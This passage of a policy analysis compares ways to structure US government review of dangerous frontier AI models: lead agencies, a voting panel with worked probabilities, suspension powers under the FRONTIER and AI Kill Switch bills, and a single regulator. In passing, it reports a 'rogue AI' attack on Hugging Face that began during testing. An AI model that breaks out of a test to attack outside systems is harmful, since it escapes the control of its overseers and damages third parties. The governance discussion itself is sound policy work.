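Under this design, one agency makes the decision after hearing from the others. Executive Order 14409 already comes close, since the NSA's director consults several other officials and then decides which models count as covered. In the example, the choice of lead agency would largely settle the dispute before anyone tested the model, because an NSA lead would ask for the hold and a CAISI lead would let the release go ahead.

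The NSA understands the threat best, but it is habitually secretive and could itself use the software flaws a powerful model might find. CAISI already works with the main developers, but it has little money, and its parent department also promotes American industry.

Tillipman would divide the work between CAISI and the NSA. CAISI would publish a common testing method and accredit outside assessors, who would test models at secure sites. The NSA would supply classified details of the threat in a confidential annex. She proposes several assessors partly because a single institution with early access to every frontier model would be an attractive target for spies and for companies seeking influence.

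Liu's October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, leaves more power with the NSA. She objects that the agency both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. She proposes that the Defense Department assign the testing to federally funded research centres that already do classified work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A centre would report each model as "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or "undetermined", and the NSA's director would make the final decision.

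The finding in the example might well be "undetermined". The director could still ask for a hold, but the file would contain a technical account of why the testers disagreed, written by people who had no part in the original dispute. The Federation of American Scientists suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. It estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 38 to 58 staff-years, and calls this a very general estimate.

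Liu passes over CAISI because she doubts it has the staff to test so many models within 30 days. The research centres she proposes would not depend on developers for money, but they would be less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for the tests.

The main objection to any lead agency is that it can listen to the other agencies and then ignore them. Defenders can answer that one official responsible for the decision will act faster than a committee, and that everyone will know whom to blame. The uranium dispute supports them, since Labor Secretary Wirtz proposed his own limit the day after the radiation council deadlocked. But the NSA's director has only a voluntary framework, not a statute to enforce as Wirtz had.

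### A panel that votes

US agencies already use a voting panel for a similar dispute. When a government hacker finds an unknown flaw in a popular program, officials can tell the company so it can fix the flaw, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. These decisions follow the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the first Trump administration published in 2017.

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an agency that knows of a software flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies that claim a stake have five business days to agree or object (law firm summary, *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*). An interagency Equities Review Board then ratifies the consensus or votes. Its members include the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Commerce and Homeland Security departments. If the board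 decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the company within seven business days when possible (EPIC, *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws*, 2017). If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must review that decision every year (International Business Times, *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*).

The board weighs four groups of interests: defence against attack, intelligence and police work, commerce, and relations with other countries (Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017)). An AI panel could use almost the same list. It could also adopt the classification appeals panel's rule that a vote stands unless the head of the losing agency appeals to the President. In the example, the panel would vote six to one for the hold, and the Commerce Secretary would have to decide whether the dispute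 was important enough to take to the President.

The chance that the hold passes can depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose each of the seven members supports it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The hold would pass about 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷) if the vote had to be unanimous, compared with about 99.7 percent under majority rule, where it fails only if at least four members object.

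If Commerce's probability of agreeing falls to 0.2, the chance of unanimity drops to 0.9⁶ × 0.2, or about 11 percent. If Commerce objects, a majority requires at least four of the other six members to agree, and the chance of that is 98.4 percent. If Commerce agrees, only three others are required, and the chance rises to 99.9 percent. The overall chance of a majority is 0.8 × 0.984 + 0.2 × 0.999, or about 98.7 percent.

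| Probability that each member agrees | All seven agree | At least four agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every member | 48% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 for six members, 0.2 for one | 11% | 98.7% |

In practice, officials do not decide independently, because they read the same test reports, work for the same President and hear from the same companies. They also trade favours, and a small agency may follow the Pentagon's lead. If all seven agencies always voted alike, either rule would produce a hold 90 percent of the time. If six voted alike and Commerce decided independently, a unanimity rule would produce a hold 18 percent of the time and a majority rule 90 percent. Majority voting therefore prevents one agency from blocking a hold, but it does not protect against a mistake or political pressure that most members share.

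The effect of requiring unanimity also depends on what the members must agree to. If all seven had to agree to hold the model back, Commerce alone could allow its release by refusing. If all seven had to agree to release it, any one of them could block the release.

The strongest objection to modeling an AI panel on the vulnerabilities board is that the board votes on what the government will do with its own knowledge, whereas an AI panel would vote on a company's product. Without a new law, the panel's votes could guide only how agencies use their existing powers, such as export controls and purchasing. The President could tell the Commerce Secretary to follow the panel's votes and dismiss a Secretary who refused. But under the stricter view of presidential power, neither the President nor the panel could sign the order in the Secretary's place.

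A panel would also need a neutral secretariat. The NSA runs the secretariat for the vulnerabilities board, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. Yet the NSA often has the most to gain from keeping a flaw secret. International Business Times reports that the NSA once told Microsoft about a flaw only after discovering that someone had stolen the tool that exploited it.

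### A committee backed by a power to suspend

Companies began to bargain seriously with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) after Congress gave the President the power in 1988 to block foreign takeovers. Congress could similarly let the President suspend a dangerous AI model for a limited time, but require a committee to investigate first. If the committee's members could not agree by a fixed date, they would have to refer the dispute to the President.

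In the example, Commerce could object but could not dismiss the question. The developer would know that a suspension was possible and would probably offer terms. It might release the model with its hacking abilities restricted, or give power companies a month's head start.

The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power of this kind if the President must disclose its use and courts can review it. The Center also suggests that Congress might be able to override the President. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress generally has to pass a law to overturn an executive action, and the President can veto that law. A suspension that expired unless Congress extended it would be a stronger check.

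Two bipartisan U.S. House bills from July 2026 would create powers to stop a model, but both give the power to a department head. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) sponsored the *FRONTIER Act*, and Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act*.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue an order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
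| Whom the secretary must consult | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce and Director of National Intelligence |
| What the secretary must find | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | That a "covered incident" has occurred |
| Deadline for companies to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Reports to Congress | Yearly summary of incidents, from 2028 | After each order |
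| Maximum fine per day | $1 million for breaking reporting or verification duties | $2 million, or $20 million for breaking the emergency provisions |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Secretary of Commerce would have to state an order's factual basis in writing, list the conditions for lifting the order, and describe any model changes that would remove the danger. Anthropic says Commerce gave it no such explanation in June.

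Neither bill would clearly produce a hold in the example. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, the one official who opposes delay. The Kill Switch Act gives it to Homeland Security, which favours the hold, but the model has not yet caused an incident. That bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Since the July attack on Hugging Face began in a test, lawyers could argue over whether it would have counted as an incident.

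The most serious objection, raised in The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch, and its critics expect it to favour its friends. Supporters can reply that the Commerce Department has already forced one company to withdraw two models, using a law written for exports. A dedicated statute could at least require evidence and give companies a way to challenge an order.

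LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### A single regulator

If the example had only one regulator, there would be no vote. The developer would need that agency's approval, and the agency's own scientists would have to determine whether the model could attack the power company by itself.

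*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three American regulators that an AI regulator could be patterned on. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design separately from its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from laboratory research until after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires separate permission to build a reactor and to run it. An AI regulator could similarly require approval before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights or sells access to it. Mark and Scher give this as an example of a legally workable policy and do not specifically endorse it.

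Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed part of such a system. Their bill would create a programme in the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before release and require developers above a set level of computing power to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)).

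Trump's order rejects the idea of "an FDA for AI", in the words of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), but builds the benchmark a mandatory system would need. Developers might be better off with a regulator in some ways. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that reviews of drugs and vehicles involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can eventually examine.

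The main difficulty with a single regulator is speed. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to grant its authority and that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could partly address this by writing the basic duties into the statute and letting the regulator update technical thresholds quickly. Other agencies could still delay the regulator's rules. The EPA already had legal authority over engineered microbes when the biotechnology committee and the White House budget office held up its rule. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would also find it hard to protect a new AI commission from the President.

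### Access, staff and deadlines

Under any of these designs, officials need access to the model. Trump's order relies on developers to offer it. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed outside verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften the findings first. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

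Incident reports should arrive while officials can still help. The Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline is a long time if an AI agent is still inside someone's network. A report due within 72 hours will contain more mistakes, but the company can correct them later.

Staff on loan from member agencies bring expertise and know whom to call. They also expect to return to those agencies, and most members of the Active Measures Working Group sided with their own agencies when interests conflicted. Permanent staff would be more independent but harder to fund under the spending rules for interagency groups. A small permanent core with technical specialists on loan would probably work best, as long as the core writes the final assessment.

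A review deadline favors whichever side benefits if the reviewer misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. The institute adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

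If a developer cannot proceed until the agencies respond, it may wait years, as applicants to Team Telecom did. A reasonable compromise would let officials extend the review deadline once, for a fixed period, if they give the developer written reasons.

### Publication, courts and Congress

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish criteria based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. Export rules for computer chips already use public measures such as processor speed.

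The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria, after a public comment period, for choosing the trusted partners who get covered models early. A partner would have to show how it would use the model to protect critical infrastructure, and would have to keep the model secure and log its use. Being the developer's customer would not be enough. The federation cites a cyber defence group that the government started in 2021 without clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large technology and security firms, and the government's advisers later asked for clearer rules. Without clear criteria for early access to models, smaller companies that run water or power systems could be left out in the same way.

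Court review is useful only if it comes quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Requiring the company to obey first is sensible if a model is doing serious damage, but harsh if the Secretary has made a mistake, because a rival may take the company's customers before a judge hears the case.

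Congress also needs to hear about serious cases before the yearly report. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press.

If a suspension order expires automatically, officials who want to extend it must show that the danger remains. An expiry date for the oversight body itself requires Congress to reconsider a design that may be outdated, but it also allows opponents to end the body by doing nothing, as the Fair Employment Practice Committee's opponents could.

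### Too little power and pressure outside the law

An oversight body can be too weak to stop a dangerous release. In the example, the developer would release the model on schedule under the reporting council. A lead agency or a voting panel could do little to prevent this if the developer refused to wait and no existing law applied.

Officials can also get the delay by asking for it informally. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch in June at the government's request, and there was no public order for anyone to challenge. A company could sue, claiming that officials had coerced it, but it would need proof, and the government is also a customer that can hurt it in other ways. Users who lost access would have an even weaker case.

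The Center for American Progress sees the same pressure in federal contracting. It points out that OpenAI signed a contract for classified military work a day after the government moved against Anthropic in a dispute over such work. OpenAI may have just wanted the business, and outsiders can't easily tell whether pressure played a part. The center also fears that officials could secretly make a model's release conditional on changes to its outputs. Kristian Stout, who generally favours lighter regulation, has a similar worry about pressure over lawful content, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

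These two dangers can make each other worse. If officials fear a release and have no legal way to stop it, they will look for an informal one. But giving them a legal power does not end informal bargaining, and may make it more effective. CFIUS has strong powers, and companies still abandon deals in private, without any court examining them.

The Center for American Progress would require disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whatever law the government used. That would cover the export controls on Anthropic, but perhaps not an informal request to OpenAI. Congress could close much of this gap by requiring officials to put any request for delay in writing, name the legal authority if there is one, and send a copy to the relevant committees. The request could lapse after a few weeks unless officials replaced it with a formal order. Some requests made by phone would still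 go unrecorded, but companies would have good reason to ask for them in writing.

### The case against any review

Some critics think even a better committee would be a mistake. Stout welcomed Trump's order because it kept review voluntary, but he warned that classified benchmarks and federal determinations could "grow teeth later". He doubts that each new model brings a sudden jump in hacking ability. If a single release adds little risk, reviewing every one creates a bottleneck that only the richest companies can get through. He compares this with the 1990s, when the government restricted encryption exports and proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device it could unlock. He thinks such security rules can protect established firms and slow innovation long before anyone acknowledges these effects.

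His argument about small steps is a good reason not to review every update. It is a weaker objection to a threshold for review, because many small improvements can add up to a dangerous ability, and a developer that stayed below the threshold would never need a review. His worry about established firms is harder to answer, because large developers have already seen a framework that smaller ones have not.

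The Foundation for American Innovation makes another criticism in *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted the day OpenAI announced its limited launch. It argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. In the example, the seven officials could adopt any voting rule and still not know what test result would justify ending the hold. Before testing, they would need to agree on what the model must fail to do, and on how much human help it could receive and still count as doing it alone.
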